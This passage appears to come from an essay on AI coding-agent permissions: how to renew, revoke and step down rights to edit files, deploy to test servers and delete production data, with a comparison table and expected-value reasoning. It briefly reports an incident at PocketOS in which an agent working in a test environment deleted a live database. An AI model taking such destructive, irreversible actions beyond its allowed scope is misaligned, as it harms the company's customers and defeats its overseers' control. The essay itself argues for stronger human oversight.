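Permissions in regular use need a real review, but reviews should be rare enough that people take them seriously. The renewal request could list what the agent did with the permission since the last renewal and make a narrower version the easiest choice. If the agent ran only four scripts last month, the user could renew permission for those four. If the user doesn't answer, the permission should end.

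### Three rights for one coding agent

Suppose a company wants its coding agent to edit project files, deploy software to a test server and delete live customer records. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) proposes widening an agent's scope only where there is evidence of, among other things, failure detection, safe recovery and human control. The three permissions differ a lot by that standard, so the company shouldn't grant them on the same terms.

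| Right | Who can revoke it | When it lapses | What triggers a step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit project files | The user, at any time | After three months without use | Repeated test failures; a person then approves each edit |
| Deploy to a test server | The user or team lead, at any time | After a major model change, or after six months | Two failed deployments in a row; the agent then prepares deployments for a person to run |
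| Delete production data | The user or database owner, until the deletion is final | After one named deletion, or after an hour | Any difference between the approved deletion and the request; the agent then loses access |

Permission to edit files needs little protection beyond the right to revoke it, because tests can catch many mistakes and version control can undo them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent's edits will require an hour of repairs next quarter, and a 50% chance that nobody would step in without a reminder. If almost nothing is lost by withdrawing the permission, a review would save about three minutes on average. That doesn't justify a meeting, but letting the permission expire after disuse takes nobody's time.

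The test server needs more care. The company can rebuild it, but the agent at PocketOS was working in a test environment when it deleted the live database. Before granting this right, the company should check that nothing the agent can reach gives access to production. A person should also run a deployment by hand every month or so, to keep the skill and make sure the instructions still work.

For production data, the right to revoke is worth very little because the worst harm comes before anyone has a reason to use it. In the two-quarter example, suppose an unsafe agent's first mistake caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 80. Even a revocable grant would then be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × (1,000 + 20) = −84. The agent therefore shouldn't have standing permission to delete customer records. It can propose each deletion for approval by a person who knows the data.

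The company should also delay the deletion itself, as Railway now does for 48 hours. If the person who approved it made a mistake, someone else then has two days to notice before the records are gone.
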